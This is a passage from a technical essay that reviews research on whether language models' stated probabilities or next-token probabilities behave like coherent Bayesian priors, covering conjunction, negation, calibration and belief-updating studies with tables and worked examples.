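Asking for several estimates of one event doesn't reliably help either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates and averaged them. One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.9%. Across the conjunction questions, the five-estimate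 format had no confirmed effect. In a separate experiment on Bayesian reasoning problems, asking four smaller models to attach weights to their estimates increased their average error by 2.75 percentage points.

Whether the models saw the related statements together mattered more. Jhang measured how far the probability of a conjunction exceeded that of its less likely part. On average, this difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the statements in separate conversations than in one reply. These averages do not show how often the models broke the conjunction rule. Even in separate conversations, Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings rated conjunctions below their less likely part on average, as they should.

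Jhang also tested three mutually exclusive options that covered every possibility. When four smaller models judged each option in a separate conversation, the probabilities summed to 100.3% on average, well below the 108.3% that the sampler predicts with N = 10 and β = 1. But individual totals must have varied, because dividing each probability by its total cut the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Judging the three options together and then rescaling gave a similar error of 7.4 points. Rescaling requires a complete list of exclusive options and corrects only the probabilities in that list.

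Joint questions have the same limit, since a model's answers to one list of events can still conflict with its answers to another. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events before they answer a single question, and penalizing them by the trader's profit. If that worked, a model would give an event the same probability whichever other events the prompt mentioned.

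## Both numbers measured on the same questions

Most tests so far asked models only for stated probabilities, so they don't show whether token readouts are any more coherent. Li and colleagues answered this for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, by measuring both numbers on the same questions. If Wagner and Abend are right, the two numbers need not match, but each can still obey or violate the probability axioms.

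### A statement and its negation

The study used 160 items, each with a short text and three possible labels, one of which applies. In 100 items, the text is a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. In one item, the premise is that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, and the hypothesis is that such screening does nothing to prevent substance abuse. Of 100 people who labelled this item, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The other 60 items each give a medical research question with passages from a study, and the label depends on whether the passages support a yes, a no or neither.

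For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether the label is X and, in a separate prompt, whether the label is not X, which made 480 pairs. Every prompt defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applies, so the wording alone implies that the probabilities of "yes" in each pair should sum to one. For the stated probability, the model gave a number for "yes" and a number for "no", and the researchers divided each by the sum of the two. They kept the model's thinking mode off throughout. In the table, an answer counts as "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5.

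| Measure | Token readout | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's total from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total minus 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "No" to both the statement and its negation | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| "Yes" to both | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |

The stated probabilities were less than half as incoherent as the token probabilities. The token probabilities for a statement and its negation tended to sum to less than 1, while the stated probabilities, when they were incoherent, tended to sum to more than 1. Averaging the two numbers would not fix this, since the pairs would still sum to about 0.105 less than 1.

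The errors also follow different patterns. Two thirds of the token pairs had sums noticeably different from 1. Most of the stated pairs summed to almost exactly 1, partly because the model used only eight different values. A model that writes 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation is coherent without any fine judgement. But with so few values, its errors are large when they occur. In 57 pairs, the two stated answers fell on the same side of 0.5. If the model wrote 0.95 twice or 0.05 twice in each of these pairs, each sum would be off by 0.90, and these pairs alone would account for 0.107 of the average error of 0.122. On that reading, the stated numbers are coherent about seven times in eight and contradictory the rest of the time.

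Neither noise nor missing synonyms for "yes" and "no" explain the token readout's errors. When the researchers repeated the questions for 20 items, the readouts hardly changed, and random variation of that size would produce an average error of only about 0.006. When they kept only the readouts where "yes" and "no" together held at least 0.8 of the probability, the average error was still 0.292. This removes the easiest defense Hofweber and colleagues could give for the Yes-No approximation, though they can still reply that the model has credences and is irrational.

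### One ticket with two prices

The token readout did worst on entailment. It gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42, although the second figure should have been 0.89.

Suppose two people use these averages to price a ticket that pays 1 if the label is entailment. The first asks the model whether the label is entailment and values the ticket at 0.11. The second asks whether the label is *not* entailment, gets 0.42, and values the ticket at 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. If the ticket costs 0.30, the first should refuse it and the second should buy it, even though their questions differ only by the word "not".

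A trader can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who sells bets at the prices set by both readouts. The trader buys a ticket on entailment for 0.11 and a ticket against it for 0.42, pays 0.53, and collects 1 whichever label is right. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage measure limits stakes to one ticket in total, which reduces the profit to 0.235. That is still more than any model lost in their tests of stated probabilities.

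Rescaling is the natural repair, but the same item can be rescaled in other ways that give different numbers. Dividing 0.11 by 0.53 gives a credence of 0.21 in entailment and 0.79 against it. Li and colleagues also asked the model to pick one of the three labels by letter, and took the probabilities of the letters. For the same label, the letter and yes-or-no readouts differed by 0.131 on average. Rescaling the three yes-or-no readouts to sum to one still left a difference of 0.085. So the two formats differ by more than scale, and a researcher who wants a single prior has to choose a format.

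### Where the probability goes missing

Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent credences in the three statements "the label is X" must average one third, whichever label is correct, and credences in their negations must average two thirds. The table compares these values with the model's averages. It also includes a third form of question, "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?", which is equivalent to asking whether the label is not X.

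| Claim | Coherent average | Token readout | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.435 | Not asked |

The token readouts for the three exclusive labels therefore summed to only 0.71. They were too low for every form of claim, and the shortfall was larger for claims that cover two labels. It was largest for claims without the word "not", so misunderstanding negation is not the main cause.

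The stated probabilities for the three labels summed to about 0.91 on the premise-and-hypothesis items and 1.22 on the medical ones. The average total, about 1.03, was close to 1 only because these errors offset each other. Testing only one of the two subjects would have been misleading about the direction of the error in the other.

A general habit of saying "no" does not seem to explain the token readout, because the errors were nearly as large where the model was confident as where it was uncertain. Suppose the habit lowered the log-odds of every "yes" by 1. Two opposite claims that each deserve 0.50 would then get 0.27, an error of 0.46 because the two should sum to 1. Claims that deserve 0.05 and 0.95 would get 0.02 and 0.87, an error of only about 0.11. The measured error averaged 0.27 on the pairs where the readout for "the label is X" was nearest to 0 or 1, and 0.30 where it was nearest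 to 0.5. Many of the confident pairs had a readout near 0 for "the label is X" but well below 1 for "the label is not X".

The token readout was more incoherent on items where the 100 human annotators disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.45. Despite its incoherence, the readout was informative, since the label with the highest readout was the reference label in 56.3% of items, against the 33% that guessing would give.

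Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one language model, with 27 billion parameters, in English, on two kinds of material, with one wording for each form of question. The two wordings of the complement, "not X" and "either Y or Z", gave token readouts that differed by 0.106 on average, so some of the measured incoherence may be sensitivity to phrasing. Larger models, or the same model with thinking enabled, might do better. Jev, whose developer trained it to return probabilities directly, missed by only 0.064 on the same pairs. *JevBench* (2026) has extended this kind of check to 50 relations between questions.

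For Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the stated probability comes closer than the next-token probability to satisfying the probability axioms, as a prior should. This is only modest evidence that the stated probability is the better candidate for the model's prior, because much of its coherence comes from the model's tendency to write 0.95 and 0.05.

### Token probabilities without a question

Earlier tests of token probabilities looked at how models continue a sentence. Betz and Richardson (2023) tested small models without chat training. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), Richardson, Anderson and other colleagues tested 12 ordinary pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

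Raw next-token probabilities need to be adjusted before they can stand for beliefs. After "A computer is not an", a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055. The completed sentence is plainly true, but "apple", "orchestra", "island" and other words would also make it true, and they all share the probability. The raw number therefore measures how "airplane" compares with other true endings. To correct for this, Richardson and colleagues multiply a token's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible endings, about 53 in this case. If 50 endings were equally plausible, each would have a raw probability of 0.02 and a rescaled probability of about 0.5. After "A computer is an", "airplane" had a raw probability of 0.00003, and its rescaled probability is still close to zero.

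They then treat each rescaled number as the probability that the model accepts the ending, and calculate the probability that the accepted endings fit a logical rule. A model passes an example if this probability is higher than it would be if every ending had a 50% chance of being accepted. For negation, a model should accept "dog" after exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a", so it passes when one of the two numbers is above 0.5 and the other is below.

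The models passed the negation test on only 16% to 23% of examples. They did about as badly on places, where a model should accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". These results look worse than chance partly because of the scale. If the rescaling leaves both numbers under 0.5, the model fails, even when it gives the true ending a much higher probability than the false one. Richardson and colleagues found the results stable under different versions of the rescaling, which partly addresses this problem, but every version still needs a cutoff.

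If a model accepts that a Golden Retriever is a dog, it should also accept that it is a mammal. The smallest Gemma model passed this test on 79.7% of examples and the largest on 45.2%, and the Llama and Qwen families also got worse with size. The larger models still represented the fact that dogs are mammals, but they had learned that writers who describe a Golden Retriever call it a dog, which raised the probability of "dog" above that of "mammal". The test allows at most a 0.25 chance of accepting "dog" and rejecting "mammal". If the rescaled probabilities are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal", that chance is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and the model fails. A small model that gives "dog" only 0.2 passes whatever it gives "mammal", because the chance can't exceed 0.2.

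The small models were thus coherent because they committed to little. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calls the general problem vacuous coherence, where a model passes a logical test by not taking a position. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their results are strong evidence that the probability of a word in running text does not behave like a credence in the sentence it completes. They are weaker evidence about the Minimal Assent Connection, which always involves asking the model a question first.

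### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* introduces CoherenceBench, a set of tests that measures both coherence and calibration. Its main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers. The model answered each factual question 16 times, and the researchers measured its confidence in three ways. They asked it for the probability that its answer was right. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the answer was correct and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They also calculated the fraction of the 16 answers that agreed.

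| Measure | Stated probability | Token readout | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| How often a right answer outranks a wrong one (0.5 is chance) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Distance from 1 of the total over rival answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average breach of the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The third row shows the most striking failure. When the model gave several different answers to one question, at most one could be right, so its confidence in them should have summed to no more than one. The average total was roughly 5.94, which is what six different answers rated 0.99 each would give. The agreement measure avoids this problem because the fractions of 16 answers must sum to one.

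A defender of stated probabilities can partly answer this by pointing out that the model rated each answer in the conversation that produced it, after the reasoning that led to it. The six ratings might therefore be six posteriors, each based on different reasoning, and a single prior need not have contained them all. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated numbers vary from run to run fits this. But if so, any one rating is a poor guide to what the model believed before it began to reason. Near-certainty in answers that are mostly wrong is also not a good posterior.

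Testing the product rule requires two-step questions. To name the city where the director of *Fight Club* was born, a model must identify the director and then that person's birthplace. Its confidence in the final answer should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second, given the right answer to the first. The stated probabilities came close to this only because nearly all of them were close to 1, and the product of two numbers close to 1 is also close to 1.

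The same questions also test No Drop. Someone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step when given the director's name, so confidence in the second step should never be lower than in the whole question. By the agreement measure, it was lower in 31% of cases. In the paper's own results, the stated probabilities and token readouts were very badly calibrated, and even the agreement measure, the best calibrated of the three, had an error of 0.25. The abstract nevertheless presents the drop in confidence as incoherence in estimators that appear well calibrated.

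Some of the 31% must be luck as well. If a model had a 50% chance of giving its most likely answer to each of two questions, 16 attempts at each would give the second question a lower share than the first about 43% of the time. The breaches of the product rule are harder to explain by luck, because their average of 0.257 is about twice the standard deviation of a share estimated from 16 attempts.

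*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also compares models before and after changes that might improve their confidence estimates, using 200 questions per test. Measured by agreement, further training on human preferences reduced the calibration error of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.365 to 0.325, but made its breaches of the product rule 15% larger. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its breaches of the product rule by 41%, but its sensitivity to paraphrase hardly changed. Coherence therefore sometimes improves along with calibration and sometimes gets worse, so a good calibration score does not guarantee coherence.

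Training a model directly for coherence may do more. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, penalised a model by the profit a Dutch book could make from it, much as Andrews and Sarkar suggest. This improved coherence more than training the model to match its confidence to whether its answers were right, and it also did so on material unlike the training questions.

### Which number tracks the truth better?

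In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the "True" or "False" readout, in which a model judges a proposed answer. A year later, Tian and colleagues asked post-trained models for their best guess and the probability that it was right. They found these stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities that came from sampling the model's answers. In 2024, however, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions.

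*Same Answer, Different Confidence* explains much of the disagreement. The researchers tested five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four sets of questions. For each question, the model wrote a short guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers then kept the guess, its stated probability and its grade the same, and changed only how they measured the token probability.

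The token score in this study is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not the share of "yes" after a question. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The score depends on the text before the answer. The researchers measured it once after the bare question and once after the full prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, at the point where the model wrote its guess.

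| Average over 20 combinations | Stated probability | Token score after the bare question | Token score where the model wrote the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Not given | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| How often a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The same answer from the same model had a token score of 0.149 in one place and 0.732 in the other. An agent that took the score as its credence would refuse an even-money bet on the answer in the first case and accept it in the second.

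The stated probability is better than the token score at ranking right answers above wrong ones after the bare question, but worse in the full prompt. Counting only clear results, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, and a similar shift appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The two token scores look equally well calibrated in the table because their large errors occur on different sets of questions. A low score is closer to the model's accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If a model is right 35% of the time, a typical score of 0.149 is off by 0.20 and one of 0.732 is off by 0.38. If the model is right 70% of the time, the errors are 0.55 and 0.03. The results followed this pattern. The score from the full prompt was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right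 less than half the time. The same measure could therefore look well calibrated in a study with hard questions and poorly calibrated in one with easy questions, or the reverse.

This cannot explain the change in ranking, because moving every score up or down together doesn't change their order. Most of the change in ranking came from the instructions. Asking for only a short guess eliminated the stated probability's advantage, while moving the word "Answer:" from one side of the conversation to the other made little difference. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word answer reflects both how likely the model is to answer briefly and how confident it is in the answer.

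Stated probabilities also depend on how an answer is worded. When the researchers put a correct answer into the prompt for the model to rate, its stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the usual form of a name than for a less usual one. On average, the model rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than another model's plausible wrong one, and it rated its own wrong answers slightly higher than other wrong answers to the same question. Marking answers correct only if they exactly matched the reference answer shifted the comparison in favour of the token score, but almost only when the researchers measured that score after the bare question.

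The choice of protocol mattered much less when the models picked a lettered option. The text before the answer then changed the rankings only a little and never changed which measure ranked better. This is somewhat reassuring for decision theory, which usually works with a fixed list of possibilities. For open questions, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* concludes that no context is neutral and recommends measuring the token score in the prompt where it will be used. That is sound advice for deciding when to trust an answer, but it is less helpful for finding the model's prior, because an agent should carry the same credence from one prompt to the next unless it learns something in between.

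A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so the probability of the final words may reveal little about its doubts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the usual measures, which take the probability of an option letter at the first token, do not capture such a model's final answer at all. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured the token probability of the label that Qwen3-32B chose in four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Without reasoning, token probability ranked a correct label above a wrong one 62% of the time, and stated confidence did so 66% of the time. With reasoning, token probability fell to 53%, barely better than chance, while stated confidence stayed at 66%.

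### Averaging over the digits

The two kinds of number can also be combined. When a model writes "95%", it had some probability of writing other digits, and this information disappears from the reply. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover it by averaging over the digits the model might have written:

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit is d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the tens digit a probability of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, and the units digit 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The first sum is 87 and the second is 4, so the confidence is 91%, although the model wrote "95%".

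This average is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit already generated, and might have been different after another tens digit. Computing the exact average would require running the model again for each possible tens digit. The error is usually small, because the tens digit contributes most of the total. For models that treat a whole number as one token, the distribution that *ConfTuner* computes would give the average directly.

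For Qwen3-32B, averaging increased the number of distinct values from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227, depending on the task. The gain is clearest in a system that answers only when confidence is high enough. On the film reviews, a threshold on the stated numbers could reject 23.6% of the cases, which left an accuracy of 97.9%, or 39.7%, but nothing in between. With the averaged number, the system needed to reject 28.1% to reach 98% accuracy.

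The researchers' main score is the average accuracy on the remaining cases as a system rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Without reasoning, the score averaged 0.713 across the four tasks for the stated number, 0.723 for the token probability of the chosen label and 0.736 for the digit average. Asking the model for its confidence four times and averaging the replies gave 0.734, but took about four times as much computation. The last two methods scored similarly, as expected, because the digit average estimates what the model would state on average over many replies.

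This makes the digit average a natural choice for anyone who takes the stated probability to be the credence but worries about random draws, because the average is a property of the model rather than of one sampled reply. The token probabilities it uses are probabilities of numerals, whose meaning still comes from the model's report. The digit average is therefore not a compromise between the stated probability and the token readout.

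For the same reason, averaging over the digits has most of the same faults as the stated number. In the sorting tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.234 for the digit average and 0.235 for the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning that rewarded calibrated confidence. On mathematics tests, averaging over the digits raised the rate at which right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones from 82.4% to 83.6%, while the calibration gap rose from 0.145 to 0.150.

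Wang and colleagues trace the remaining fault to the confidence numbers the model tended to state before that training. They call the spread of these numbers the "confidence prior", which differs from a prior in decision theory. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward a number only when the model writes it, so the model gets little training in when to use numbers it rarely writes. After training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples with a balanced range of confidence levels, the same reinforcement learning cut the calibration gap on the mathematics tests from 0.145 to 0.086.

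It is less clear whether a digit average is also more coherent than the number the model writes. Freedman and Toni tried a similar average on GPT-4o, and it improved some of their results and worsened others.

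## Whether either number responds to evidence as a prior should

The tests so far check a model's probabilities at a single moment. A prior also combines with evidence to produce a posterior, so researchers can give a model evidence and see whether its probabilities change as a prior should.

### A prior is the average of its posteriors

In the barometer example from the first section, the agent has a credence of 0.40 in rain and a credence of 0.45 that the barometer will fall. If the barometer falls, its credence in rain rises to 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.667. If not, it drops to 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.182. Weighting each posterior by the probability of reaching it gives back the prior:

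0.45 × 0.667 + 0.55 × 0.182 = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40

Every coherent agent that plans to conditionalize meets this averaging condition. It follows from the law of total probability, which Potash used to test stated probabilities. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes the law as a way of forgetting or ignoring facts. Here, summing over what the barometer might do gives the credence of someone who hasn't looked at it. The condition also means that an agent can't expect evidence to raise its credence on average, so if one result would raise it, another must lower it.

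An agent that breaks the condition can lose money whatever happens. Suppose its credence in rain would drop only to 0.30 if the barometer didn't fall. Its posteriors then average 0.465, but its credence today is 0.40. A trader buys a ticket on rain from the agent for 0.40 and sells it back after the barometer reading, for 0.667 if the barometer fell or 0.30 if it didn't. To cover the risk, the trader also sells the agent 0.367 of a ticket on a falling barometer, at the agent's price of 0.45 per ticket. The trader gains 0.065 either way, the gap between the average posterior and the prior.

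Bayes' theorem also determines how much each piece of evidence should change the agent's probability. The odds of rain are its probability divided by the probability of a dry day, so they start at 0.40 / 0.60, or 2/3. A falling barometer has a probability of 0.75 before rain and 0.25 before a dry day, so its likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is 3.

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

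The odds become 2, which is a credence of 0.667.

### Every prompt is already evidence

A language model's probabilities are always conditional on a prompt. With an empty prompt, its next-token distribution covers the ways a document might begin and gives no probability for a claim such as "it will rain." To get that probability, someone has to ask the model about rain, and the model then conditions on the question, so no probability taken from a model comes before all evidence.

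People are in a similar position, since someone who hasn't looked at the barometer still knows the season and the country. A model's prior for a piece of evidence can mean its credence when the prompt contains the question but not that evidence. In this sense a model has a prior for every prompt, and two prompts with the same relevant information should give the same prior. Stated probabilities don't always meet this requirement, as the remarks about coffee and phone batteries show.

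"The prior" can also mean a single set of credences that, combined with the information in each prompt, would explain the model's answers to many prompts. No single reply contains this prior, so a researcher has to infer it.

A prompt containing "the barometer has fallen" gives the model a report of the fall, which writers may be more likely to mention before rain. Suppose a fall followed by rain has probability 0.30 and a fall followed by a dry day has probability 0.15, and writers mention the fall nine times in ten before rain but only three times in ten before a dry day. The probability of a mentioned fall is then 0.30 × 0.9, or 0.27, with rain and 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045, with a dry day. A perfect model of text would therefore move to 0.27 / 0.315, or 0.86, for rain, while an agent that saw the barometer itself should move to 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. A token readout that seems to overreact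 may be correct about the text.

### How predictions can contain a prior

A theorem of de Finetti's explains how a system that only makes predictions can have a prior. Suppose a predictor watches a series of coin flips that could go on indefinitely, and it gives the same results the same probability in any order, so that heads then tails is as probable as tails then heads. Statisticians call such a series exchangeable. De Finetti proved that the predictor's probabilities must then be a weighted average of those given by simple hypotheses, each of which says that the flips are independent and the coin has some fixed chance of heads. The weights on these hypotheses are the predictor's prior.

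The weights sum to one and change by conditionalization as the flips come in, so they act as a prior over the hypotheses, even though the predictor need not represent any hypothesis. For example, a predictor might behave as if the coin were equally likely to have a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of heads. Its probability of heads on the first flip is 0.50. After one head, the weight on the 0.8 hypothesis rises to 0.8, and the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A predictor that was certain the coin was fair would have stayed at 0.50, so the change in the predictions gives some information about the prior.

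Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem in their work on incoherent stated probabilities. They write the probability of the next token as

P(next token | prompt) = ∫ P(next token | θ) P(θ | prompt) dθ

where θ is the underlying probability of the event in the question and the next token is the number the model states. They assume that a model would report θ truthfully. On this reading, a model's distribution over numerals is a posterior over θ. The imaginary model that states 40% six times in ten is then 60% confident that the chance of rain is 40%, and its credence in rain is its average reply, 0.40.

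This interpretation, like Goldstein's football example, favours the average of many replies over the most frequent one. Zhu and Griffiths connect their formula with the Bayesian Sampler by treating the two as approximately equal, which works only when the replies are roughly symmetric around one number.

De Finetti's theorem assumes that observations are exchangeable, but text isn't. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words and should have different probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the assumption may not strictly hold for tokens, but defend it as a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Even so, a single question about rain is not a series of similar observations, so the theorem gives no weights for it. The theorem is better suited to prompts that list coin flips or patient records, where the order shouldn't matter. But a model's predictions may depend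 on the order even there, as Dixon found with medical evidence, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prior lies behind the predictions.

### How far token probabilities move

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested the token probabilities of base models from five families. They used GPT-4o to write at least five possible answers and 20 pieces of evidence for each of ten subjects. When the subject is novelists, the text says that the speakers have been discussing literature, and the model continues the sentence "My favourite author is".

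The researchers measured three probabilities in separate runs of the model:

- The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after the opening text.
- The likelihood is the probability of a piece of evidence, such as a preference for reading "social observers", after the text has named Austen as the favourite.
- The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after the text has given the evidence.

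They did the same for other authors and compared them in pairs. For Austen and Shakespeare, with evidence x, the two updates are

expected update = log [P(x | Austen) / P(x | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [P(Austen | x) / P(Shakespeare | x)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

Bayes' theorem requires the two updates to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 cases. Imran and colleagues also fitted a line to the cases, which would have a slope of 1 if the model updated perfectly, and counted how often the two updates went in the same direction.

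| Model | Billions of parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models had higher coefficients (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906), but every model updated too little. With the largest Qwen model's slope, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by only about 1.7. An agent that updated this way would raise its credence in rain from 0.40 to 0.53 after the barometer fell, instead of to 0.67.

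Some of this shortfall may come from measurement, because random errors in the expected updates flatten the fitted line even for a model that updates perfectly. If such errors explained the whole shortfall, the slope would be at least the square of the coefficient. For the largest Qwen model, the slope is 0.48 and the square is 0.55, so some of the shortfall appears to be real. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the square is 0.23, and random error could account for all of the shortfall.

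Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable text. Some of their evidence is dozens of words long, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. That product depends on phrasing as well as on what the evidence shows about the speaker's taste. The probabilities of Holtzman and colleagues' answer options also depended on phrasing.

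As a test of a prior, the coefficient misses two kinds of error. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect coefficient. The observed update also subtracts the starting point, so if Shakespeare's name is so common that the model gives it ten times too much probability both before and after the evidence, the error cancels. A model could therefore pass the test even if its token probabilities started at the wrong level, and in decision theory the starting level affects what the agent should do.

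Imran and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether these token probabilities are accurate proxies for the beliefs that would guide action. Hofweber and colleagues would add that the norms of coherence don't always apply to base models. The results show that the token probabilities of larger base models carry information about how to update, but they don't support using those probabilities as a prior without correction.

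### Stated, token and sampled confidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared stated probabilities, token probabilities and sampled confidence in the post-trained models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It tested them on questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, first without evidence and then with different kinds of passage.

They tested whether confidence moved in the right direction, not whether it moved by the right amount. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. More reliable evidence should also raise it more than less reliable evidence. To vary reliability, they changed how credible the source was, how detailed and recent the evidence was, and whether it came from an experiment.

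| Passage | What should happen | Stated | Token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | Confidence rises | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Contains false information | Confidence falls | Clear fall only in GPT-4o | No clear change | No clear change |
| Belongs to another question | No change | Fell | Fell | No clear fall |
| More reliable instead of less reliable | Higher confidence | Higher | No consistent difference | Higher |

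Stated confidence did better than token probability on reliability, which counts in its favour because a posterior should depend on how strong the evidence is. But it reacted badly to irrelevant passages. On science questions, a passage from another question lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.861, while false evidence lowered it only to 0.875.

Part of this may have a reasonable explanation. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions fell from 67% to 53% when it saw irrelevant passages, so it had reason to be less confident in its answers. Passages from a completely different set of questions had less effect. A person given an odd passage as "evidence" might also wonder whether they had misunderstood the question.

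A more serious limitation is that the confidence score is for whatever answer the model gives, and evidence can change that answer. Suppose a model is 90% confident that animal cells use mitochondria to get energy from food, then reads a false passage and switches to chloroplasts with 80% confidence. Its confidence score has fallen by only 10 points, but its credence in mitochondria has fallen from 90% to at most 20%. The same effect could explain why false solutions to mathematics problems raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

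Kim and colleagues' results therefore show more about how confidence responds to evidence in general than about whether a model has a prior for any particular proposition. To test a prior, researchers have to keep the proposition fixed, as Imran and colleagues did.

### A population and its parts

The averaging condition also applies to estimates about groups. If a population is half men and half women, and 40% of the men and 56% of the women support a policy, then 48% of the population must support it. A model that gives these figures for men and women but estimates 55% for the whole population is inconsistent.

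*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) applies this test to leading models from several developers. The researchers split a population in two and kept splitting each part. They asked a model about the groups at each level and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole. They found widespread violations of the law of total probability across several kinds of problem.

The errors had a pattern that the paper calls the macro fallacy. When the models answered as members of a population, estimates built up from small groups were often closer to real human data than the models' direct estimates for the whole population. The models evidently had information about the groups that their direct estimates didn't fully reflect.

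A prior must already include what the agent expects to believe after each possible piece of evidence, and these models' direct estimates failed to do so. A researcher who wants one number as the prior could use the direct estimate, which the model actually gave, or the combined estimate, which is often more accurate. The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether its "estimates" are stated numbers or token probabilities, so the result doesn't favour either of those as the prior.

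Potash did measure stated probabilities, and in the best models they nearly satisfied the averaging condition, at least on problems like the one about the textile plant.

### Inferring a prior from a chain of predictions

Researchers can also infer a prior from a model's predictions and check whether it agrees with what the model states. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) infers a prior by chaining many predictions together. The researchers told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again about a man of that age, and repeated the process. The starting age matters less with each round, and the predictions should settle into GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

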